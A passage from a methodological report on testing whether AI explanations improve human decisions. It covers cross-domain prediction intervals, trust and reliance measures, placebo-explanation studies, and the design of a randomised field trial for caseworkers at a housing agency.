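The experiment with online workers tested whether the results transfer to new users, and it suggests that they do for circuit boards. It doesn't establish that novices could use X-ray heatmaps, since they might not recognise a lesion even inside a marked area.

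Moving from circuit boards to X-rays changed what people had to decide, as well as the users, the AI, the setting and the time available. The benefit held up despite these changes, which is encouraging, but if it had disappeared, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Moving to fraud review would be a larger change still, because feature weights would replace heatmaps, and analysts can't check a weight by looking at a picture.

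A new institution may do the same work under different conditions. One factory might retest every rejected board, so a false alarm costs almost nothing, while another scraps them. Pay, deadlines and the share of faulty items also vary. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effect of that share by having breast radiologists reread old screening mammograms, half of which came from women with cancer. Without AI, the radiologists caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, where cancer was rare. Some of the increase may be due to the test setting, but a hospital can't assume its staff will behave as they would in a study where cancer is common. The factory and mammography studies each used a single site, so neither tested transfer between institutions.

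### How a faithful explanation can stop being useful

One way to test whether a heatmap is faithful is to cover the area it marks and check whether the AI's score changes as much as the heatmap implies. If a heatmap method passes this test on both circuit boards and X-rays, it is equally faithful in both domains, but its usefulness also depends on what the user can do with the marked area.

On a circuit board, the AI might lower the score because of a speck of dust. The heatmap correctly marks the dust, and the inspector sees that it is harmless and approves the board. On an X-ray, the AI might react to a shadow where two blood vessels cross. The heatmap correctly marks the shadow, but the radiologist may not be able to tell it from a lesion, and the mark could make the AI's mistake more convincing. In another factory, each photograph might show only one solder joint. A heatmap would correctly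 mark that joint every time but give the inspector no useful information.

Developers should still repeat the faithfulness test in every new domain, since a method can fail there. But how well an explanation's properties match the user's task may be a better predictor of usefulness. Nofshin and colleagues explored this match with simulated users.

### One protocol for several domains

In a cross-domain test, a domain is one task done by one group of users at one institution, such as circuit-board inspection by experienced staff at a factory. Researchers would run the same experiment in each domain and measure how the results vary between them.

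The protocol should use the same comparison in every domain. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the AI's output alone, with an explanation, or with a placebo, such as a heatmap from a different image. Training, instructions and the timing of the advice should also follow the same rules across domains.

The study also needs a large pool of AI mistakes in each domain. If 50 participants each see five mistakes drawn from a pool of 100, the study covers many kinds of error without showing anyone an unusual number of mistakes. The analysis should allow for differences between images as well as between people.

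Researchers should choose domains by characteristics they state in advance rather than by which companies are interested. The heatmap studies suggest three characteristics: whether the AI is more accurate than its users, whether users can easily check what the explanation points to, and whether the users are experts. With two levels each, these give eight combinations. A study of ten domains could cover every combination once and repeat two of them to see how much domains of the same type differ. Five datasets reviewed by the same group of people, as in the recent study of SHAP versions for fraud review, would not count as five domains.

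Every domain should report the same basic outcomes: the share of faulty cases missed, the share of good cases wrongly rejected, how often people followed right and wrong advice, and the time taken. Each institution can then decide how much weight to give each type of error. A study that built one set of weights into its main outcome would hide how much the results depend on them. The rates that Senoner and colleagues report imply that, per 1,000 images, heatmaps prevented about 15 missed defects and 38 false rejections in the factory. In radiology, they prevented no missed lesions and about 81 false alarms. If every error counts the same, heatmaps helped more in radiology, with 81 errors avoided against 53. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, they helped more in the factory, with a weighted total of about 192 against 81.

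Before collecting data, researchers should register the size and direction of the effect they expect in each domain. For example, they might predict a gain of 5 to 9 points where marks are easy to check and −1 to 3 where they are not. Otherwise they could explain almost any pattern afterwards, as the comparison of the four heatmap studies shows.

### The range to expect in a new domain

Suppose explanations improve balanced accuracy by an average of 4 points across the domains tested. A company in a new domain needs to know how far its own result could be from that average. If *k* is the number of domains, a 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new one is

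mean ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²).

Here *τ* is the between-domain deviation, or how much the true effect varies from one domain to another. SE is the standard error of the mean, and *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. The multiplier grows as the number of domains shrinks, because *τ* is hard to estimate from only a few domains.

With ten domains, a deviation of 3 points and a standard error of 1, *t* is 2.306 and the interval is

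4 ± 2.306 × √(9 + 1) = 4 ± 7.3,

or about −3.3 to 11.3. The interval for the average effect is much narrower, at about 1.7 to 6.3. The study would therefore have shown that explanations help on average, but explanations could still do harm in the next domain. On these figures, the chance of that is about one in eight.

In the next table, the mean and the deviation stay the same and only the number of domains changes. Each domain's result is assumed to have a standard error of 1 point.

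| Domains | *t* | Interval for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Cannot be computed |
| 3 | 12.71 | −40.6 to 48.6 |
| 5 | 3.18 | −6.6 to 14.6 |
| 10 | 2.31 | −3.3 to 11.3 |
| 20 | 2.10 | −2.5 to 10.5 |
| 40 | 2.02 | −2.2 to 10.2 |

Senoner and colleagues tested only two domains, which leaves no degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is undefined. Their gains of 7.7 and 4.7 points are good evidence about those two experiments, but they provide no usable estimate of how much the effect varies across other kinds of work. Adding the chocolate and mammography studies would not solve the problem, because they measured different outcomes under different designs.

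Recruiting more people in each domain helps little. The factory experiment, with 48 workers, had a standard error of 2.2 points, and reducing that to 1 would take about 230 workers. In a ten-domain study, using 48 people per domain instead of 230 would widen the interval only from ±7.3 to ±7.4, provided the estimate of *τ* stayed at 3. Smaller samples make that estimate less reliable, but a study with a fixed budget should usually add domains rather than people per domain.

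Even with data from an unlimited number of domains, the interval for a new domain would be about −1.9 to 9.9 points, because the effect varies between domains. Narrowing it further requires knowing why the effect varies. Suppose the average gain is 6.8 points in five domains where people can easily check the explanation and 1.2 points in five where they can't, with a remaining standard deviation of 1 point within each type. The interval for a new domain, now with seven degrees of freedom, would be about 4.0 to 9.6 if checking is easy and −1.6 to 4.0 if it is hard. A factory where the heatmap's marks are easy to check could then adopt heatmaps with some confidence, while a hospital where the marks are ambiguous would know to run its own test first.

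All these intervals assume that the new domain resembles the ones in the study. If only well-run companies with accurate AI agreed to take part, the formula would still produce a range for a struggling company with a poor model, but readers would have little reason to believe it.

### Testing the prediction on a held-out domain

The researchers can check that assumption by setting aside an eleventh domain and predicting its result before anyone sees the data. The measured result will have its own sampling error, so the variance of that error must also be added under the square root. If the standard error in the new domain is 1 point, the range for the measured result is about −3.6 to 11.6.

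A range that wide is very hard to miss, so a result inside it proves little. A more demanding test compares two predictions. The simple one is that every domain will gain 4 points. The other is based on the domain's characteristics and, in the example, would be 6.8 points for an easily checked task. If the measured gain is 7, the prediction based on characteristics is off by 0.2 points and the simple one by 3. If the gain is 3, the simple prediction is closer, and the apparent effect of ease of checking may have been due to chance.

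The result from a single held-out domain can also support the wrong prediction by chance, so setting aside three or four would be better. When that is too expensive, the researchers can leave out each of the ten original domains in turn and predict its result from the other nine. This is a weaker test if they chose the characteristics after seeing all ten results.

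## How trust studies are designed

Researchers testing an explanation system in a new domain often ask people how much they trust the AI, or test how well people can predict its output, because checking professional decisions against the truth is slow and expensive. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and it may not match their reliance, which is what they do with the system's advice.

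### Predicting the AI or making the decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online workers 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time and gave it two styles of explanation. One showed four other plates the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants who saw explanations got one style for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12.

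In the proxy version, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. They already knew the true fat content, because the aim was to test their understanding of the AI, not their knowledge of food. In the decision version, 102 people answered the question themselves: 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
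|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decisions: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decisions: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

On the proxy task, people predicted the AI equally well with either style of explanation, but when they made the decisions themselves and the AI was wrong, they did much better with examples. Neither style made the AI easy to predict, since participants could have scored 75% on the proxy task by predicting that the AI would always be right. Explanations still seem to have helped with the decisions. Participants were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with the recommendation alone, and 74% with both a recommendation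 and an explanation. Copying the AI would have made them right 75% of the time.

Ratings were no better a guide. In the decision task, people trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they missed more of its mistakes. Ratings from the proxy task favoured examples, but with only two styles, a measure could pick the better one by chance half the time. Because it compared only two styles, the experiment can show that proxy tasks and ratings sometimes mislead, but not how often.

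Buçinca and colleagues think the mismatch comes from attention. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding, so people making decisions may have been more inclined to skip them. They may also have taken a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent AI. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't record how closely participants read the explanations.

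The wording of the trust question is enough to explain why the ratings failed. Participants rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", which is about the system's overall performance. Because the system is right three times in four, a person can reasonably agree with the statement and still not know which recommendations are wrong.

### Explanations with nothing in them

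Placebo explanations help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. The idea comes from psychology, where Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people would accept a small inconvenience when given a reason with almost no content.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with placebos on a question few people can answer without help: when to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Their 189 participants chose claiming ages for invented people, using details such as marital status and expected lifespan. After each of 10 practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages. A third of participants saw nothing more, a third also saw a placebo explanation, and a third also saw a useful one. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebo stated that 70 would bring the most benefits. The useful explanation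 said that a person with a long lifespan gains from higher monthly payments.

Participants then faced 10 new scenarios without help, and earned a bonus that shrank with every year of error. Their average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. The error was clearly lower after useful explanations than after placebos. Useful explanations also led to higher bonuses than no explanation, though the difference in average error was not quite statistically significant. The placebo group did no better than the group without explanations.

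Shymanski and colleagues report that people were equally satisfied with the agent that gave placebos and the one that gave useful explanations. The satisfaction scores were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But two of the three statements used for those scores were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and a person can enjoy using an agent without believing it taught them anything. On three other statements, about whether the explanations had helped, useful explanations scored somewhat higher. That difference was not significant, but the data couldn't establish equivalence either. So the ratings were a poor way to detect useful explanations, though they may have reflected some difference.

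People who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was −0.32). They rated the explanations after the test, when they had seen their errors and bonuses, so doing well may have made them think better of the explanations.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* reports similar results from the same team's chess experiment. Participants practised two tactics with an agent that recommended moves. A placebo explanation might state that the move was the most advantageous, while a useful one might state that it attacked the king and a rook at once. People who had seen useful explanations scored higher on later puzzles without help than those who had seen placebos, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

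The chess study shows how easily a study's design can interfere with its results. In the pilot, participants earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without a mistake, so they had no reason to keep trying after making one. The researchers changed the rule so that each mistake cost 20% of the bonus. In the main study, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. This slowed and perhaps annoyed the groups that received explanations, which could have hidden a real gain in satisfaction. The researchers also discarded 44% of the test attempts because they were incomplete, took too long or contained too many mistakes. This filter removed almost the same share from each group, which makes it less likely to have biased the comparison.

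Neither experiment supported the team's prediction that a placebo explanation would satisfy people more than no explanation. In the Social Security study, the only rating all three groups gave was of how well the practice section had prepared them, so the study was a weak test of the prediction.

The fraud analysts gave low ratings to placebo explanations made from random inputs or irrelevant facts, which are easy to recognise as useless. A placebo that fluently restates the answer is harder to dismiss, so it is a stricter control for written explanations.

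### Why more trust can be a bad result

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See, who call it an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, stress that this attitude can be right or wrong. If a system performs badly, distrust is the correct response. An explanation that exposes a bad model should therefore lower trust, and a study that counts every rise in trust as a success would score that explanation as a failure.

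Explanations can also raise trust by hiding a model's faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it. Written reasons also made wrong advice more convincing to the medical students. To limit over-reliance, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that they would then correct unreasonable doubt.

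A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of it in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas. Both measures require people to make a decision, see the advice and then decide again.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks only at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
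- Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks only at cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

In a hypothetical study, loan officers judge 100 past applications with an AI's advice, then 100 similar ones with the same kind of advice and an explanation.

| Officer's first judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Finally right, advice only | Finally right, with explanation |
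|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With advice only, RAIR is 10/20, or 50%, and RSR is 7/10, or 70%. The explanation raises RAIR to 75% and lowers RSR to 40%. Accuracy rises slightly, from 77% to 79%, but accuracy alone would not show that officers now switch to wrong advice twice as often.

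The AI in this example is right 80% of the time, so officers who always copied it would be more accurate than both groups, with an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. A bank might accept such copying while the AI is more accurate than its officers. But if the economy changed and the 20 and the 10 in the table swapped places, the officers would be right more often than the AI. If they responded to advice as before, their accuracy would be 79% without the explanation and 75.5% with it. The bank could calculate this in advance from the two measures, but not from a single accuracy figure.

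Real experiments have found the same kind of trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise. The drop in RSR, for instance, could have been anywhere from 1% to 25%.

A single score that combines following correct advice and overruling wrong advice can hide which of them changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations affected people's willingness to follow the AI about equally whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be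 chance. If an AI is usually right, following it more often will raise the combined score even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

Researchers use different terms for the same kind of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, shows that when a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, this is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Readers comparing studies should look at the underlying counts.

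Both measures also discard most of the data. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 images, the AI is wrong on five, and the radiologist's first answer is right on four of those five. The radiologist's RSR then depends on only four decisions, so changing one of them moves it by 25 percentage points.

### Design choices and their costs

RAIR and RSR depend on a first judgement, which shows what the person would have decided without help, but asking for one changes the task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the model's formula. The model badly overpriced a few unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

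In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model's big mistakes. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, and the researchers did not find this effect. In the fourth, participants made no guess or estimate beforehand, and the effect returned, except among those who got a message pointing out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with detail, and that looking at the apartment first gave them a chance to notice what was odd.

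Asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice can reduce the over-reliance a study is trying to detect. If a hospital's software shows advice immediately, a study that asks doctors to commit first will probably underestimate how often they follow bad advice. Changing the software to make people think first also has a drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that such measures can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. To avoid the measurement problem, researchers can ask a randomly chosen half of the participants for a first judgement. They can calculate RAIR and RSR for that half and compare its final accuracy with the other half's, but this design needs more participants.

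Control groups have a similar drawback, since every added group leaves fewer people in each. Besides the AI's output alone and a placebo, a study may need a control for format, which is easy to overlook. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among members of the public and medical students. People reported better understanding and more trust with the alternative, but largely because they preferred text to charts. Without versions in the same format, the researchers might have attributed the difference to the method. Placebos are also hard to justify in live care, where someone might act on them.

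Participants in a trust study need something at stake because trust, on Lee and See's definition, requires vulnerability. A participant who loses nothing by being wrong can claim to trust any system. Bonuses help, but they reward only what the researcher chose to measure. People paid for accuracy may read every explanation carefully, whereas at work they also have other cases waiting.

A study also needs a known share of AI errors to measure how people respond to them. Buçinca and colleagues placed six errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so that everyone saw three in each half, and varied which meals had the errors. This keeps the two explanation styles comparable, but people may be tired by the last two errors. Errors also have to be more common than in real work for each person to see several. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*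 gave 72 physicians six cases each, with serious errors planted in three. A physician who finds the AI wrong in half the cases may become more suspicious of it than they would be of a product in daily use.

Recruiting experts keeps researchers from mistaking a beginner's needs for a professional's. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, staff with less expertise tended to find an AI tool more helpful, even without an explanation, and adding explanations did not significantly change participants' trust or satisfaction. But experts are scarce, and those who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

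When each participant tries every version, differences between people don't distort the comparison, so the study needs fewer participants. This design also introduces order effects, such as the practice and tiredness that may have affected the fraud and ultrasound studies. Varying the order between participants spreads these effects evenly across versions, but it doesn't remove what people carry over. For example, someone who learns from a good explanation may use that knowledge when the next version offers none. Seeing every version also makes the differences more noticeable than they would be to an employee who sees only one.

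Having participants use the AI repeatedly over several weeks would show whether an early reaction lasts. This is one way to make a study more realistic, but it also makes the study harder to control, because some people drop out, colleagues compare notes, and the developer may update the AI halfway through.

To allow for differences between people and between cases, researchers commonly use a mixed-effects model such as

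log-odds of a correct decision = *a* + *b* × explanation + *c* × AI wrong + *d* × (explanation × AI wrong) + person + case.

The last two terms give each person and each case its own adjustment. The coefficient *b* is the effect of the explanation when the AI is right, and *b* + *d* is its effect when the AI is wrong.

Ignoring which answers came from the same person makes results look more certain than they are. Buçinca and colleagues found 68% accuracy without explanations and 74% with them, but their reported statistics imply that they treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. If each person gives *m* answers with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the true variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 24 answers per person and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.15, and the reported *p*-value of 0.02 becomes about 0.13. It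 is therefore uncertain whether having explanations improved accuracy. The result about wrong recommendations is safer because that analysis compared each person with themselves.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and interviews

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes an early scale with only two rating questions, which ask whether the person trusts the machine and whether they are prepared to rely on it. The scale therefore mixes an attitude with a prediction of the person's own behaviour.

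The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has seven positive statements and five negative ones, and its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single continuum. Researchers often reword the statements, replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely check whether the new version still measures trust.

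Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. The answers fitted acceptably only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two separate scores rather than as opposite ends of a single scale.

Very different people can get similar combined scores on a trust questionnaire. A doctor who finds the AI often useful but occasionally alarming might rate every statement 5 out of 7, whether it is positive or negative. To combine the answers, the researcher reverses the negative ones, so that 5 becomes 3, and gets an average of 4.2. A doctor with no opinion, who answers 4 throughout, gets 4.0, yet the first doctor may double-check everything and the second may not bother.

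The two scores may partly reflect wording, since people often answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. The participants also watched an AI instead of working with one. The study supports reporting trust and distrust separately, but it doesn't show that either score predicts what someone will do.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between how often people followed an AI's recommendations and their questionnaire score for trust and willingness to believe it. The score accounted for 18% of the variation in following advice, but only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the explanations. People who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores, perhaps because people who trust an AI less are more likely to check its sources. A company that selects a design for its high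 trust score might therefore select the one whose sources people check least.

Behaviour is a more direct guide to results, but it doesn't show why people act as they do. A nurse may follow an alert because she trusts it, because hospital policy requires it, or because she has no time to question it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study of reliance alone doesn't measure trust. This limitation matters more to a hospital that wants to know why its staff ignore a good system than to one that wants safer decisions.

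Interviews can supply those reasons. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues spoke to 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and thought they would matter less as staff got used to a system and learned whether it was useful. A one-hour experiment with new users could therefore overstate an explanation's long-term value, though the clinicians were predicting future use, which the study did not observe.

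Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same alert. This didn't bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate, but the researchers had picked only cases where it was. Staff on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is accurate, and conflicting reasons might be a useful sign that something is wrong.

People's reports of their own understanding are not always reliable. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was until an interviewer explained it. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave physicians information about the quality of a model that predicted outcomes for invented cancer patients. The physicians then rated the model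 as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation they had read about.

Asking people to think aloud can change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through the meal decisions, eight preferred the explanations that used examples. Most people had also preferred these in the proxy task, but not when they made the decisions silently. Talking about the explanations may have made participants pay more attention to them. The group was also small and mostly graduate students, so they may just have had different preferences.

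### Two clinical studies of trust and acceptance

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three forms of AI advice on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with a clinical explanation. For each form, the clinicians made decisions about six written cases before and after seeing the advice, and the researchers varied the order. The clinicians accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than in either other form.

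This design includes a first judgement, a control without an explanation and a varied order, so it avoids several of the problems above. But the published abstract reports only acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, not whether decisions improved. Acceptance rises when clinicians move towards the advice, even if the advice is bad. Clinicians who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept the advice more, but this doesn't show that they were right to. The comparison may also have mixed content with format, because SHAP usually appears as a chart and a clinical explanation as prose. Putting the SHAP weights into sentences would have helped to separate the two.

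In May 2026, Adams, Marx and colleagues released a larger trial of a method called atomic fact-checking, which splits an AI's treatment recommendation into single claims and links each one to the clinical guideline that supports it. The trial randomised 356 clinicians and collected 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 per clinician. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making an AI transparent.

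An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for repeated ratings by the same people. The explanation's design is also promising, because clinicians can check a specific claim against a guideline but can't check a SHAP weight that way. However, the abstract reports only trust, not decision quality or whether clinicians accepted the recommendations. Clinicians might have trusted the recommendations because they checked the claims, or because a list of linked sources looks careful. The second reason roughly fits how physicians in Hussain's study reacted to validation details.

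The headline trust figure of 66.5% doesn't show whether clinicians trusted correct recommendations more than incorrect ones. Suppose 80% of the recommendations were correct. The figure would be the same if clinicians trusted correct and incorrect recommendations equally, or if they trusted 80% of the correct ones and only 12.5% of the incorrect ones. In the first case the explanation method makes the AI more persuasive, and in the second it helps clinicians find mistakes. Researchers could distinguish the two cases with ratings alone by including some wrong recommendations and reporting trust in them separately.

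Trials can also measure decisions directly. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with serious errors planted in them. Scores for diagnostic reasoning, the main outcome, were significantly lower in the group with flawed suggestions. The trial did not compare explanations. Adding source-checked claims to the suggestions for half of each group would show whether the extra trust that Adams and colleagues measured helps physicians or leaves them more exposed to errors.

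## What a large-scale field test requires

Researchers can plant serious errors in advice about invented patients, but not in advice about people who are waiting for treatment. In a field test, they have to learn from the mistakes that happen in ordinary work. None of the studies above tested the incremental value of explanations in this way, so the example here is invented.

A public agency in an EU country decides claims for a housing allowance. Its 600 caseworkers, who work in 40 offices, each decide about 1,500 claims a year. For the past year, software has recommended whether to pay or refuse each claim, without giving reasons. Caseworkers can follow the recommendation, overrule it or escalate the claim to a senior colleague. They wrongly refuse 2% of all claims and wrongly pay 8%, for a total error rate of 10%. The supplier now offers an explanation that lists the three pieces of evidence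 that most affected the recommendation and links to the documents.

The agency wants to know whether caseworkers decide better when they see this explanation as well as the recommendation. Both groups in the test therefore see recommendations from the same model, but only one group sees the explanation. Claimants in both groups still get whatever reasons for a refusal the law entitles them to, because the test changes only what the caseworker sees.

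### Four stages

The agency registers its plan, including a condition for passing each stage, before it collects any data. The thresholds below are examples, and a hospital would set stricter ones.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run (six weeks) | The software explains live claims, but no caseworker sees the explanations | Explanations load within two seconds for 99% of claims, pass the agency's faithfulness tests, and show no serious fault in a random 300 |
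| Supervised pilot (four weeks) | 20 caseworkers see explanations, and a senior colleague checks every refusal before it goes out | Caseworkers open at least 70% of explanations in the last week, take at most 10% longer per claim, and no explanation contributes to a wrongful refusal |
| Randomised trial (four months) | 480 caseworkers take part, and half of them see explanations | Errors fall significantly, their total cost falls, and the results rule out a rise of more than half a point in wrongful refusals |
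| Monitored release (six months, then follow-up) | Offices get explanations in random order | Error rates stay within the range that the trial led the agency to expect |

The silent run finds technical faults before they can affect anyone. If reviewers find no serious fault in 300 random explanations, the true rate of serious faults is probably below about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). A rarer fault could still affect thousands of people in a service that decides 900,000 claims a year, so in the pilot a senior colleague checks every refusal.

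The pilot's twenty caseworkers are far too few to show whether decisions improve, so a promising error rate would not justify skipping the trial. The pilot is meant to find out whether people open the explanations, misread them or slow down.

Existing programmes and guidelines cover parts of this sequence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines model testing, red teaming (people deliberately trying to make a system fail) and field testing with users. The agency could use red teaming in its silent run by having staff invent false claims and check whether the explanations make them look sound. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early, small-scale clinical evaluations of AI decision support, fits the pilot. Researchers who follow it report how people used the system, what errors and harms occurred, and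 what they changed during the evaluation. It doesn't set conditions for passing, so the agency still has to choose its own. For the main trial, the agency could follow Agweyu and colleagues, who reported their Kenyan trial under CONSORT-AI, a guideline for trials of AI, and a companion guideline for cluster-randomised trials.

### Randomising claims, caseworkers or offices

Randomising individual claims would need the fewest people. Each caseworker would see explanations for a random half of their claims, so differences in skill between caseworkers would largely cancel out. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose this method for their three fraud analysts.

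In live work, a caseworker might learn from several explanations that expired rental contracts often lead to a refusal, then check the dates on the next contract even though that claim has no explanation. This is contamination, in which the control condition receives part of what the researchers are testing. If explanations reduce errors from 10% to 8%, but half of the improvement carries over to claims without them, the trial would compare error rates of 8% and 9%. Detecting that smaller difference takes nearly four times as many decisions. Contamination can also exaggerate a benefit, if caseworkers come to depend on explanations and do worse without them.

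Assigning each caseworker to a single group avoids this problem, though colleagues can still talk to each other. The clinical officers in Kenya worked in separate consultation rooms, and only the AI group's logins displayed the AI's advice. Even so, officers from both groups treated the same patient in 306 consultations, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the AI. The housing agency's escalation procedure also mixes the groups, because senior colleagues receive difficult claims from both. Those colleagues should therefore work from the file and the recommendation, without the explanation.

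Assigning whole offices would prevent nearly all contamination, and it makes sense where people decide as a team, as on a hospital ward. But offices differ in their managers, claimants and local rents, and randomising 40 offices is much less likely to even out these differences than randomising 480 caseworkers. For the main trial, the agency therefore randomises caseworkers within each office. It uses blocks of varying size, as in Kenya, so the groups stay balanced and nobody can predict the next assignment.

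In a staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge design, every office starts without explanations, and a few randomly chosen offices get them each month until all have them. This suits an organisation that can't train everyone at once, and the random order provides some extra evidence for little extra work. But because explanations become more common over time, their effect can be confused with that of other changes. If the government simplified the rent rules in the fourth month, for example, errors would fall just as most offices were getting explanations. The analysis therefore has to compare offices in the same month, which is impossible by the end, when every office has explanations.

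### Working out the sample size

Suppose the smallest improvement that would justify buying the explanation is a fall in errors from 10% to 8%. The agency wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. It also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two error rates, the number of independent decisions per group is

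*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives about 3,210.

Decisions by the same caseworker aren't independent, so the agency multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the multiplier used for repeated answers in trust studies. If the agency checks *m* = 100 decisions per caseworker and the correlation between them is *ρ* = 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs about 19,100 decisions, or 191 caseworkers.

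Checking more decisions from each caseworker does little to reduce the number of caseworkers needed. With 1,000 decisions each, the multiplier rises to 50.95 and the requirement falls only from 191 to 164 caseworkers per group, while the number of decisions to check grows more than eightfold. With only 20 decisions each, each group needs 313 caseworkers but about a third as many checks as with 191. Adjusting for caseworkers' earlier error rates would help more. If those rates account for half of the differences between caseworkers, the requirement would fall from 191 to about 111.

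Randomising offices requires another correction. If each office has 15 caseworkers and decisions by different people in the same office have a correlation of 0.01, the correction adds 100 × 14 × 0.01 = 14 to the multiplier.

| What the agency randomises | Multiplier | Needed to detect a fall from 10% to 8% | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | About 1 | 65 caseworkers in total | High |
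| Caseworkers | 5.95 | 191 caseworkers per group | Moderate |
| Offices | 19.95 | 43 offices per group | Low |

The agency has only 40 offices, so it could not run the last design at all.

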